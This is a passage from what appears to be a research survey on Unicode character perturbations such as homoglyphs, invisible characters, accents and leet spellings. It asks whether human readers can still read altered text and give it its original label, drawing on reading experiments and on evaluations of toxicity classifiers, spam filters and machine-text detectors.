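For a sentence of 60 altered letters, the chance of identifying every letter is only 29.8%. But if context lets the reader correct 95% of the mistakes, the error rate per letter falls to 0.1%, and the chance of recovering the whole sentence becomes

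$$0.999^{60} = 94.2\%$$

The account number stays at 85.1% because it has no context to help a reader correct it. The sentence has an even larger advantage for most labels, since a reader can miss a word or two and still assign the same label.

Some numbers do contain redundancy. International bank account numbers have two check digits, which software can use to detect a single wrong digit and stop a payment to the wrong account. But the check does not show which digit is wrong, and people don't do the calculation in their heads, so it doesn't help them read the correct number.

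The rules for visible alterations in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* fit this reasoning. The researchers changed at most one character per word, altered only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, and left web addresses, e-mail addresses and phone numbers untouched. These contact details are the hardest parts of a spam message for a reader to reconstruct, and the parts the spammer most needs the reader to get right.

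Even a long sentence can lose its label if alterations make the words that determine the label unreadable. Boucher and colleagues altered "You are a coward and a fool" with hidden letters and backspaces, and its score from a toxicity model of the time fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Readers can still see the original insult on a screen that applies the backspaces. If visible changes had instead made "coward" and "fool" unreadable, the remaining words would fit "You are a genius and a saint" equally well. This problem especially affects toxicity benchmarks, because alterations that target the words a model relies on will often hit the words readers rely on too.

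### When readers recover a different word

A reader can identify every character correctly and still get the wrong meaning. In Spanish, "año" means "year" and "ano" means "anus", so removing the tilde from the ñ produces another real word. In "feliz ano nuevo", most Spanish readers would understand "happy new year" and assume the writer had no ñ on the keyboard. A reader who sees "ano" alone as a search term has no context to suggest that it means "year".

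Even a complete sentence may not reveal that a character has changed. "Hablo con el jefe" means "I speak to the boss", while "Habló con el jefe" means "he or she spoke to the boss". Both are ordinary sentences, so a reader who receives the wrong one has no reason to suspect a mistake. The accent doesn't affect the topic, but it changes the answer to a question about who spoke to the boss.

Whether an accent changes a word's meaning depends on the language. English does not use the macron to tell words apart, so "democrāts" can only be an odd spelling of "democrats". In Māori, "keke" means "cake" and "kēkē" means "armpit". A list of accents that are harmless in English therefore can't be reused for a Māori benchmark.

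Homoglyphs can also form a word in the language they come from. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") looks the same as the English "cop" in most fonts. Everyone will read it as "cop" in an English sentence, but a Russian speaker who sees it alone may well read "litter", which matches the stored characters. Names are even harder to judge, because "Muller" and "Müller" could be two people or two spellings of one person's name, and we can't tell which from a dictionary.

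### Which labels depend only on meaning?

Suppose the reader has understood the altered text perfectly. Whether the label stays the same now depends on the task.

| Task | What decides the right answer | Effect of a legible alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The general subject, usually clear from many words | Hardly ever changes the answer |
| Sentiment | A few words of praise or blame, and words such as "not" | Rarely changes the answer |
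| Toxicity | Often one insult or threat, together with the tone | Rarely changes the answer, though a disguise can affect the tone |
| Spelling correction | The intended word | Leaves the corrected text the same |
| Spelling check | The characters themselves | Can turn "correct" into "incorrect" |
| Exact-match answer | A precise string | Can change the answer, or make a good answer fail |

Topic labels tolerate the most damage. An article about a football match is still about football even if a tenth of its words are unreadable, but the sentiment of a film review can switch from negative to positive if the reader misses one "not".

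Changing "democrats" to "dem0cr@ts" preserves the label in only one of the two spelling tasks. If the model has to restore the correct spelling, both versions should produce "democrats", so the benchmark can keep its original label. If the model has to say whether the spelling is correct, the right answer changes from yes to no, and keeping the original label would penalise models for answering correctly.

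In exact-match tasks, even an invisible change can alter the correct label. Boucher and colleagues ask how many characters are in a string that looks like "123". A person reading the screen would say 3, but the correct answer is 100 because 97 zero-width non-joiners follow the digits.

The grading program can also mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose a passage names a company as "pаypаl", with Cyrillic letters, and a model copies the name to answer a question. A reader sees the right answer, but a program that compares it with the Latin "paypal" records an error. The benchmark builder could compare the skeletons of the two names instead, but not for passwords or serial numbers, where 1 and l must stay distinct.

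In a web address, a change that no reader notices can make the original label wrong. A message that links to PayPal's real site may be genuine. If Cyrillic lookalikes replace letters in the address, the link leads to another domain, which may belong to a criminal. Boucher and colleagues trace the trick back to July 2000, when someone collected passwords through an address that spelled "paypal" with a capital I at the end. Readers would still call the Cyrillic version of the message genuine, but the correct label could now be phishing. A filter that blocked it would then be correct, but the benchmark would count that as an error. Most browsers reveal the difference by displaying the Cyrillic address in a coded form, but a printed copy of the message would not show it.

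### When the disguise is a clue

A reader who sees "fr€e m0ney" can understand the words and also wonder why someone spelled them that way. If spammers use such spellings more than other people do, the spelling is evidence that the message is spam. Bayes' rule gives its effect on the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid \text{words, disguise})}{P(\text{not spam} \mid \text{words, disguise})} = \frac{P(\text{spam} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{not spam} \mid \text{words})} \times \frac{P(\text{disguise} \mid \text{spam, words})}{P(\text{disguise} \mid \text{not spam, words})}$$

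Suppose a message has a 30% chance of being spam based on its words alone, and that disguised characters are 20 times as common in spam as in other messages with similar words. Disguised characters then raise the odds of spam from 3:7 to 60:7, a probability of about 90%. A careful reader who understands every word of both versions could therefore correctly label the plain one "not spam" and the disguised one "spam".

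Readers may take a disguised word as a sign of harmful intent, which mostly affects the labels of harmless texts. If the original was already spam, the disguise gives readers one more reason to keep the label. The same is broadly true of insults, since a writer who disguises one probably expected a filter to catch it. But people also disguise words for harmless reasons. Someone looking for support may write "su1cide" because they believe the platform hides posts containing the word. The strength of the evidence therefore varies between communities, and a benchmark builder can't assume that a disguise always indicates harm.

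Invisible characters give an ordinary reader no such clue, but software can detect them. According to Boucher and colleagues, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters in 2018 after people found them in blackmail e-mails. The presence of these characters is real evidence that a filter can use to flag a message as suspicious, even though the recipient sees nothing unusual.

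Unusual characters can also suggest where a text came from. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi reported finding narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. People took the spaces for a hidden watermark, while OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Either way, the spaces were a clue to authorship as long as few human writers used them.

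A benchmark can create a false clue of this kind if its builder alters only the machine-written texts, because the alteration then identifies the machine-written class perfectly. A detector that labels any text with an odd character as machine-written will get an excellent score, even though it would mislabel every human-written text that contains one.

### What happens when both classes are altered

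Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of machine-written text for this problem. They sampled 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents from each of two collections. They ran the usual one-sided evaluation, which alters only the machine text, and a two-sided evaluation, which makes the same kind of alteration to both machine and human text.

Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written document a higher "machine" score than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a guess scores 0.5. They also set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, and then counted how many altered human documents it flagged. These are the results for four of the detectors on the first collection, RAID, when the alteration was the insertion of zero-width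 characters:

| Detector | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, machine text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% |

The log-likelihood detector, which scores a text by how predictable a language model finds it, appears almost perfect in the one-sided test (0.996 before rounding). In fact it had become little better than a guess, because the zero-width characters made human texts look machine-written too. Shill and Nandi measured such shifts in units of the original gap between the average scores of the two classes. In the example they give, zero-width characters moved machine text 1.4 units towards "machine" and human text 2.3 units. The one-sided gap therefore grows from 1 to 2.4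 units, while the two-sided gap shrinks to

$$1 + 1.4 - 2.3 = 0.1$$

The one-sided test was misleading in the opposite direction for the RoBERTa classifier. Its AUROC of 0.02 suggests that it ranks almost every pair of texts in the wrong order. When both classes were altered, it performed close to chance, because the characters pushed the scores of both towards "human". RADAR improved on the one-sided measure but flagged none of the altered machine texts at the 1% threshold, so the improvement had no practical value.

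Across both collections, Shill and Nandi examined 162 combinations of detector and alteration, with alterations that also included paraphrases and synonyms. In the one-sided test, detection appeared to improve in 39 combinations, 31 of them significantly. In the two-sided test, it improved significantly in none and became significantly worse in 93. Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered texts better with the Falcon-7B models its developers recommend than with the smaller GPT-Neo, but with Falcon it flagged 99.9% of the human texts that contained zero-width characters, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo.

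Removing the zero-width characters brought the log-likelihood detector's false alarms from 98.5% back to 1.0%, which confirms that the characters alone had caused the increase. Homoglyphs were harder to clean up. Unicode's full confusables list changed 15% of the unaltered RAID documents, while a table of 47 selected pairs changed 3%. The full list also increased false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. The documents were all in English and date from 2024 or earlier, and several detectors use old, small language models. Current products may therefore give quite different percentages, but the flaw in the one-sided comparison does not depend on the detector's age.

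The same design would improve toxicity and spam benchmarks, but altering a text's characters can change whether it counts as toxic or spam, while its authorship stays the same. Benchmark builders should therefore have people relabel the altered texts from both classes before counting false alarms.

The table below lists the assumptions that each family of perturbations is most likely to violate, using the short names from the list at the start of the section. These are rough judgements for sighted, fluent readers unless otherwise noted. "Task" appears only where the stored characters can themselves change the right answer, because in other cases whether that assumption holds depends on the benchmark's question.

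| Perturbation | Assumptions under most strain | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Rendering, task, evidence | A font shows a box, a character count changes, or a filter has good reason to be suspicious |
| Reordering controls | Rendering, task | The screen shows 1234 while a payment program uses 4321 |
| Deletion controls | Rendering | A program ignores the backspaces and shows the hidden letters |
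| Near-identical homoglyphs | Rendering, task | The font lacks the character, or a link leads to another site |
| Looser look-alikes | Characters, words | A reader mistakes one digit of a code for another |
| Added or missing accents | Characters, meaning | "Año" becomes "ano" |
| Fullwidth and mathematical letters | Rendering, evidence | A screen reader skips the word, or the styling suggests an advertisement |
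| Digits and symbols for letters | Words, evidence | A short word becomes ambiguous, or the disguise suggests spam |
| Split Chinese characters | Words, meaning | A reader takes 女子 for "woman" instead of 好 ("good") |

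## How well do people read text with altered characters?

When someone alters the visible characters of a text, readers have to recognise each one and put the intended words together. Researchers have measured how well people do this in four main ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Measure | What the reader does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Says whether the text is readable | People misjudge how much they have read correctly |
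| Preference | Picks the more readable of two versions | Both versions may lead to the wrong word |
| Reading time | Reads while a device records the time | A reader can be quick and wrong |
| Recovery | Writes down the original text | Ordinary copying mistakes look like misreadings |

Recovery is the strongest measure because only it compares what people read with the original words. Reading time is a better measure of reading effort.

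People can underestimate or overestimate how much of a disguised sentence they recognise. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found that some people who said they recognised part of a sentence typed all of it, while others who said they recognised all of it typed only some of the words.

An opinion about what other people could read is even weaker evidence. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, wanted to display university assignments so that students could read them but text-recognition software could not. They altered images of the text, not its Unicode characters, and interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology about the results. All four found text readable under vertical stripes but unreadable under diagonal ones. The settings listed for the main software test put the stripes at 25 degrees, so the experts' approval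 of vertical stripes doesn't apply to the version that defeated the software. The team left formal reading studies to future work.

### What reading experiments have found

Leet spelling replaces letters with digits and symbols, as in "M4T3R14L". Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested whether people recognise such words automatically. Their participants were Spanish-speaking students who did not know leet, 28 in one experiment and 24 in another. On each trial, a screen displayed a row of hash marks for half a second, then a string called a "prime" for 50 milliseconds, and then a target. The student pressed a button to indicate whether the target was a real word. A prime appears too briefly for most people to notice, but it can speed up the response to a target that resembles it.

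These are the average response times, in milliseconds, when the target was a real word such as "MATERIAL":

| Prime | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 651 | 558 |
| Look-alike digits (M4T3R14L) | 655 | 563 |
| Look-alike symbols, such as € for E | 649 | 556 |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 668 | 607 |
| Digits that look different (M6T2R76L) | not tested | 599 |
| Symbols that look different | not tested | 581 |

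Readers were only 4 or 5 milliseconds slower with look-alike digits than with the word itself, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The digits had to resemble the letters, since readers were 36 milliseconds slower with "M6T2R76L" than with "M4T3R14L". García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues (2015) cite several other studies for the view that readers of leet words automatically access both the form and the meaning of the original.

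But the target was always an unaltered word, so the 4 or 5 milliseconds do not measure how long people take to read "M4T3R14L" or a sentence of such words. The experiments still suggest that people need no training to read a 4 as an A. Perea and colleagues thought the effect might be much weaker for a word with several digits in a row.

Researchers have to time people reading a whole sentence to measure how much jumbled letters slow them down. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tested a claim from an early-2000s internet message that jumbled words are easy to read. The message credited the finding to researchers at Cambridge University, but the paper explained that this research did not exist. Thirty students read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. In the jumbled versions, about 40% of the words had letters in the wrong order.

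| Position of the jumbled letters | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said there were a few words they had not understood. People can evidently fail to understand a word and still follow the sentence. They may also not notice that anything was wrong, in which case their self-reports would not show the 11% loss of speed. According to a web page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, readers are often unaware of jumbled letters inside words.

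Jumbled words still contain the right letters. Most Unicode perturbations replace letters, and this can slow people down far more. Rayner and colleagues summarise an experiment from 1975 that measured reading time when other letters replaced some of the originals:

| Position of the replaced letters | Similar shapes | Different shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | 2 times as long (pncblem) | 3 times as long (prkylem) |
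| End of the word | 2 times as long (problnc) | 3 times as long (problky) |
| Beginning of the word | 2.5 times as long (qroblem) | 4 times as long (fyoblem) |

Comprehension also suffered, except when letters inside the word were replaced with similarly shaped ones. These replacements were easier to see than a good homoglyph, because the c in "pncblem" is plainly a c, whereas a Cyrillic а still looks like an a. But the results show why limiting the number of changed letters does little to guarantee legibility. People took longer to read text with changes like the one in "qroblem", which has one wrong letter, than text with changes like those in "pncblem", which has two.

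For a benchmark, the extra reading time matters less than whether readers identify the right words. An annotator who takes four times as long can still choose the correct label. But someone scrolling through messages on a phone may give up, so a patient annotator's label might not reflect what people understand in ordinary use.

### How much of an altered sentence can people write down?

*Text Processing Like Humans Do*, the 2019 work that treated look-alike swaps as one general family, includes a recovery test. Its program, VIPER, goes through a text and replaces each character with a fixed probability. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* compared three ways of choosing the substitutes:

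- The image-based set compares small pictures of the characters and picks from the 20 closest. It can turn one letter into another, such as h into b, and it also alters digits and punctuation.
- The description-based set uses the official Unicode names and picks characters that count as the same letter in the same case, such as à for a. A few look quite different. One substitute for i is the Cyrillic и, which resembles a reversed n.
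- The easy set has one substitute for each letter, with an added mark above or below it, such as ĉ for c.

Six university employees and students with native or near-native English tried to write down the original sentences. They worked on 60 to 120 sentences per condition, and no one saw more than 20 from the same condition. The researchers calculated an error rate for each answer:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{character edits needed to turn the answer into the original}}{\text{length of the longer of the two}}$$

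The annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every condition, even when VIPER replaced characters with a probability of 80%. In the image-based and description-based sets, they made more mistakes as the probability rose, but in the easy set their error rate was almost the same at 40% and 80%.

The annotators copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences exactly, because they misspelled words or typed the wrong kind of quotation mark. They copied 75% of the sentences in the easy set exactly. Since they made about as many mistakes without the accents, the errors in the easy set are not evidence that the accents made those sentences harder to read.

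The image-based substitutes were harder to read than the description-based ones, perhaps partly because only the image-based set altered numbers, which were especially hard to recover. In one example, "3,000 workers" became what looks like "3,080 workers". A reader who writes down 3,080 has read the altered sentence correctly, and nothing in it suggests that the original number was different.

Researchers still use VIPER's easy substitutes. *See the Text* (2025) replaced letters with accented versions at probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% to compare two ways of feeding text to a language model. The recovery results support using accented letters for English, but not for languages such as Spanish, where an accent can change a word's meaning.

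#### Why 93% of characters is not 93% of words

Take a hypothetical text of 20 five-letter words, or 100 letters, in which a reader gets 93 letters right. If the seven mistakes fall in seven different words, the reader has recovered only 13 of the 20 words, or 65%. If they fall next to each other, they may affect just two words, which leaves 90%. If each letter had an independent 93% chance of being right, the expected share of correct words would be

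$$0.93^5 = 69.6\%$$

A mistake can also be a typing error by someone who read the word correctly, so people may have understood more words than they typed correctly.

A reader can recover 18 of 20 words and still miss the insult that decides the label. VIPER's error rate counts a wrong quotation mark the same as a wrong letter that turns "now" into "not".

An average of 93% could mean that every sentence has a few mistakes, or that most sentences are perfect and a few are unreadable. The unreadable ones would be invalid examples, so a benchmark builder needs the results for each sentence. The sentences in this test were also ordinary prose, such as reports about company production and share prices. Abusive messages often contain slang and invented words, which make a damaged letter harder to guess.

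### Choosing the more legible of two words

Recovery tests take time because people have to type. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) used a faster method to collect about 30,000 judgements. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some of the letters with similar-looking characters from a pool of 12,287. Annotators saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original, and chose whether the first was more legible, the second was more legible, both were equally legible, or neither was legible. The researchers called the dataset LEGIT.

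The annotators compared the two versions in three rounds. In each new round, the versions were more alike in how heavily they were altered, so the annotators faced harder choices near the limit of legibility.

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and accepted only those with a good record there. Even so, 686 people failed the first quality check, many of them apparently spammers, and 150 remained. Those who passed typically took 30 to 45 seconds to compare 20 pairs of words, or about two seconds per pair, which is long enough to form an impression of which word looks clearer but not to work out a difficult one.

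Three annotators judged each pair in the test set. All three chose the same option for 49.1% of pairs, two of the three agreed for 43.6%, and all three differed for 7.3%. Seth and colleagues removed the pairs with no agreement and took the 92.7% with at least two matching answers as a sign that the task was well defined. But if three people pick at random from four options, at least two will give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Unanimity is more informative, because random choices would produce it only 6.3% of the time.

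The annotators may have agreed about legibility more than 49.1% of the time. If one person prefers the first version and another finds both equally legible, their answers differ, but both consider the first version legible. The researchers used this reasoning to turn the choices into separate judgements for each word. They counted a preferred version as legible and left out the other, because the choice didn't show whether the annotator could read it.

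### The "man" and "ban" problem

Seth and colleagues argue that LEGIT gives a lower bound on legibility. Its annotators saw single words, but people reading a sentence can also use the context, so a word that is legible alone should be legible in a sentence too.

The annotators judged legibility but never wrote down what they read, so their judgments don't show that they identified the original word. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to look like "ban", which an annotator who hasn't seen the original will find perfectly legible. They excluded words of fewer than four letters to make such collisions rarer, but longer words can also collide, such as "hired" and "fired".

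Readers can often tell from the rest of the sentence that they have misread a word. If "man" is altered to look like "ban", nobody who reads "the ban ate his lunch" will think that a ban ate anything. But "the council opposed the ban" makes as much sense as "the council opposed the man", so the reader will confidently misread the word, and the LEGIT method would record the perturbation as legible.

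The paired display may also have made words easier to read than they would be in a real message. If the p in "planet" is badly damaged in one version and the t in the other, an annotator can combine the readable letters from both, while the recipient of a message sees only one version. LEGIT's legibility estimates are therefore probably too low for long words in sentences that help readers guess them, and too high for words spelled much like others.

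A recovery test on one altered word at a time would come much closer to a lower bound on legibility, because each answer would show whether the reader had read the word as "man" or "ban", and context would usually improve the result. The test would take longer than two seconds a word, but a benchmark builder could use it on a sample of the words that decide the label.

### Can a program take the place of readers?

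If a program could predict legibility, a benchmark builder could check millions of altered texts without asking anyone to read them. Seth and colleagues tested several predictors against their annotators' judgements. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of words the program calls legible that annotators found legible) with recall (the share of legible words that the program finds):

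$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect predictor scores 1. The "heavily altered" words below had more than 40% of their letters replaced.

| What the predictor uses | F1, all test words | F1, heavily altered words |
|---|---|---|
| How many letters changed, and how close a match each substitute was | 0.665 | 0.256 |
| Pixel distance between the characters | 0.845 | 0.583 |
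| Distance inside a text-recognition model | 0.868 | 0.654 |
| The same recognition model, trained on LEGIT | 0.905 | 0.726 |

Counting changed letters predicted legibility poorly, which fits the experiments with "pncblem" and "qroblem". But the gap between its F1 score of 0.665 and the trained model's 0.905 may be exaggerated. The trained model's reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 70% of its test words were legible, while those for the letter count imply that about half were. F1 scores tend to be higher when more of the words are legible. If 70% are, calling every word legible gives an F1 score of 0.82. The trained model does better than that, with an accuracy of 86.8% against 70%.

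The trained model's F1 score was 0.960 on words that all three annotators agreed on and 0.850 on words that only two agreed on. It is therefore less reliable for borderline words, where a benchmark builder most needs help.

Pixel distance has a simpler flaw, which is that it doesn't reliably show whether readers will see the same letter. A capital A shares few pixels with a lowercase a, but everyone who reads English knows they are the same letter. An h and a b are close in pixels, but swapping them can produce a different word. Reading researchers measure similarity better by testing which characters people confuse. *Visual similarity effects on masked priming* started from published tables of letter confusions, then used an identification test to make sure that its substitute digits and letters were equally similar to the originals. For A, the similar substitutes were 4 and H.

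A program that perfectly predicted the answers of LEGIT's annotators would also repeat their mistakes. If they called "ban" legible when the original was "man", the program would too. Seth and colleagues also gave their predictors the original word along with the altered one. This is convenient for a benchmark builder, who always has the original, but it lets the program compare the two words, while a reader has to identify the altered word without seeing the original.

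Seth and colleagues used the trained model to select legible perturbations for a test of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The model's precision on LEGIT was 91.4%. If each word it approved had an independent 91.4% chance of being legible, the chance that ten altered words in a comment were all legible would be

$$0.914^{10} = 40.7\%$$

Context would make many of the others readable, so the comments were probably more readable than this suggests. But an error rate that looks small for single words can leave a lot of doubt about whole comments. In the same test, VIPER's easy substitutes hardly affected Detoxify, because its tokeniser removed the accents and turned "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". A classifier can therefore pass a test of accented letters without processing the accents.

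#### Current AI models as readers

Recovery tests can also use a language model in place of a person. Seth and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 1,000 words that annotators had found legible, and it recovered fewer of them as the share of altered letters rose. GPT-3 is long out of date, but studies of newer models that process images have found even larger differences from human readers.

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) split English words such as "hardware" into two halves, coloured one half red and the other green, and printed them on top of each other. They also cut up the characters of Chinese idioms and joined the pieces into new shapes. Ten native speakers read every item correctly. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then among the strongest available, but none read more than 20% of the English words or about 5% of the idioms.

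Model accuracy also did not predict which items were harder for people. The models read "keyboard" correctly in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none, while people reported no real difference in difficulty. Human scores were all 100%, so the test was too easy to reveal small differences between items. Even so, the results show that a model's failure on these images is not a sign that people would struggle to read them.

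Newer models can also miss text that people read easily. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) created 300 images with two letters in each position, one drawn as a sharp outline and the other as soft shading. Ten people typed what they could read, with instructions not to guess. When the images were shown at full size, they got 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded texts exactly right. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined texts but at most 1% of the shaded ones. Telling the models exactly where to look made almost no difference.

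When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines became unreadable and the models read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded texts, compared with 98.7% for people. So a model can match human readers at one image size and fail almost completely at another. The study tested unusual images rather than Unicode substitutions, and the models may do much better on accented letters or "dem0cr@ts". The results show only that a benchmark builder would have to compare a model with people on the same kind of change, displayed at the same size.

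A model can also seem to read text that people could not. Language models are good at predicting words, so they may recover the original from a few surviving letters or because they have seen the sentence before. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests whether models copy a string such as "stsndord" as it appears or silently change it to "standard". The test uses English, Chinese and Korean documents with about 5% of their characters altered.

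*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) ran a similar test with Ancient Greek and Arabic. Changing the order of the words had little effect on how accurately models transcribed a page. Altering the words themselves raised the models' median error by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 in both languages for traditional recognition software. The models seemed to rely partly on what the text ought to contain. People do this too, but a model that has seen far more text may be able to correct alterations that people can't.

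#### The circularity of testing one model with another

Suppose a benchmark builder alters 100 texts and people can read 90 of them. A model used to judge legibility can read only 60 of those 90, so the benchmark keeps only those 60. If the model under test can read the same texts as the judge and no others, it will have no failures on the benchmark. But it would fail on the 30 texts that people can read and the judge removed, so the benchmark misses failures on 33% of the 90 legible texts.

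The judge can also make the opposite mistake and guess the original of a text that nobody can read. The benchmark then keeps an invalid example and may count an error against a model that guesses less well. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk of shared failures but does not eliminate it, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed on the shaded letters.

A benchmark builder can still use a program to rank the altered texts, then ask people to read a sample from the whole range, including texts the program rejected. Leaving those out would hide any legible texts the program had wrongly rejected. If the program is an AI model, it should receive an image of the text as readers see it, because the stored characters could reveal a hidden letter or distinguish two characters that look identical on the screen.

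### Which readers?

Most of the people in these experiments were fluent adults, and many were students. Participants were aged 19 to 40 in a 2024 study of distorted words, *Top-down feedback normalizes distortion in early visual word recognition*, and 23 to 40 in a 2026 study of look-alike letters (such as "NEVTRAL" for "neutral"), *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*. Neither study included children or older people. Older people often have weaker eyesight, so they may find small accents and faint marks harder to see, and children know fewer words that could help them work out a damaged one.

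Both studies also left out people with reading difficulties. The 2024 study recruited 240 Spanish speakers with no language or literacy disorders, and all 30 participants in the 2026 study reported no history of reading problems. This is sensible in an experiment about how skilled readers recognise words, but the results provide little evidence about people with dyslexia, who may already read ordinary text slowly and make more mistakes. If altered characters add to that difficulty, text that most annotators can read could be unreadable to a recipient with dyslexia.

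Results for one script may not apply to another. LEGIT, VIPER's recovery test and the shaded letters all used English text. Zhang and colleagues also tested Chinese, but they used well-known four-character idioms, which readers can often identify from two or three characters. Readers don't have this context when characters are isolated. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), two annotators tried to recover the original Chinese character from each of 572 altered forms. Language skill also matters within a script, because a learner who doesn't know the word "lexicographic" cannot use it to fill in a missing letter.

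Familiarity with online spelling probably matters less for simple substitutions than for dense ones. The Spanish students who had never learned leet responded almost as quickly after "M4T3R14L" as after "MATERIAL". But Perea and colleagues used only four digits, chosen because they look like letters, and they describe some forms of leet as extremely complex. Members of an online community may read its usual spellings at a glance, while outsiders may have to work letter by letter. Testing only one group would miss this difference, so a legibility score should be reported with a description of the readers and how much altered text they normally see.

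## Do people who can read the altered text also give it the original label?

Most people who can read the altered text probably give it the original label, but a reading test cannot show this, because people can recover every word of a text and still label it differently. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) collected altered spellings that people had posted on social media, such as "repubLIEcans". English readers can recognize the word as "Republicans", but the capitalized "LIE" adds an accusation of lying, so a harmless sentence about Republicans may no longer be harmless with this spelling.

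Ye and colleagues showed five paid workers each altered sentence beside its clean version and asked them to judge the quality of the alteration. Sentences with respellings of this kind passed 88.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of alteration. Because the workers could see the clean version, we can't tell from their answers how they would have labelled the altered sentence alone.

People can also keep the label without recovering every word. Let $R$ mean that a reader recovers the original text, and $K$ that the reader gives it the original label. Then

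$$P(K) = P(R)\,P(K \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(K \mid \text{not } R)$$

A recovery test measures only $P(R)$, the proportion of readers who recover the text. Suppose 95% of readers recover a text, and the original label is chosen by 90% of them and 60% of the other readers. Then $P(K)$, the proportion of all readers who choose the original label, is 88.5%. That figure alone does not measure the alteration's effect on labeling, because some readers would have rejected the original label for the unaltered text too. A study therefore needs readers' labels for both versions.

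### Retyping and labelling accented sentences

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) gave people both a reading test and a labelling test. All of them except Blessing had also worked on *Bad Characters*. They added up to five combining accents to a sentence, which changes its appearance slightly and can confuse models that read text as an image. With five accents, the accuracy of IBM's toxicity classifier, which received its text from text-recognition software, fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. The researchers tested models of the time, and they note that deleting the accents before the text reaches the model stops the attack completely.

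They then surveyed 200 workers on Mechanical Turk who had at least a US high school education. Six identical, low-quality responses failed the checks, leaving 194. In the reading test, respondents retyped short, harmless sentences, leaving out the marks. In the labelling test, they saw twelve other sentences and ticked any they considered toxic, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

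The survey form shows five sentences to retype, but the paper gives accuracy for only three, between 93.3% and 97.9%, and does not explain why the other two are missing. Most mistakes replaced a marked word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub" or "John laid" for "John lay". The "laid" answers may not be reading mistakes, because the original sentence, "John lay the ball in the box", is not standard English, and some people may have read "lay" correctly and fixed the grammar.

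The labelling results for the six sentences whose original label was toxic were:

| Sentence, without the marks | Respondents who ticked "toxic" | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| You are a coward and a fool. | 97.9% | Toxic |
| A sentence ending in "asshole" | 96.4% | Not toxic |
| I didn't vandalize your user page, idiot. | 94.8% | Not toxic |
| Your house is ugly, too. | 93.8% | Not toxic |
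| Your mother is illiterate! | 93.3% | Toxic |
| this band sucks anyways | 80.4% | Toxic |

For the six harmless sentences, such as "It did not rain", between 98.5% and 99.5% of respondents left the box empty. The classifier called three of these sentences toxic. An empty box counted as "not toxic", which inflates the respondents' percentages because anyone who could not read a harmless sentence, or skipped it, was still counted as correct.

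Boucher and colleagues took their survey results to suggest that human accuracy "is unaffected by the presence of diacritical marks". The survey cannot establish this, because the paper reports no test of the same sentences without marks. About 38 of the 194 respondents did not tick "this band sucks anyways" as toxic. They may have struggled with the marks, but more likely they didn't consider an insult to a band toxic and would have left the plain sentence unticked too. Having a second group label the plain sentences would have shown whether the marks affected accuracy.

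The results do support the narrower conclusion that the classifier's six wrong answers are real errors. A clear majority gave each of the twelve altered sentences its original label, so all twelve are valid examples by majority vote.

This finding is less certain for other texts. The researchers chose the sentences by hand, looking for short ones and, among the toxic ones, for fairly mild language. Short sentences are easy to check mark by mark but give a reader little context. (A later section considers whether twelve sentences are enough to generalise from.) The retyping task came first on the form, with an example that turned "The wâll jš red" into "The wall is red". Respondents had therefore practised ignoring the marks before they labelled anything, and were probably less inclined than an ordinary reader to wonder why someone had written that way.

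The survey also can't be used to estimate $P(K \mid R)$, the share of successful readers who keep the original label, because people retyped one set of sentences and labelled another. Researchers would have to ask each person to label a sentence and then retype it to measure this share.

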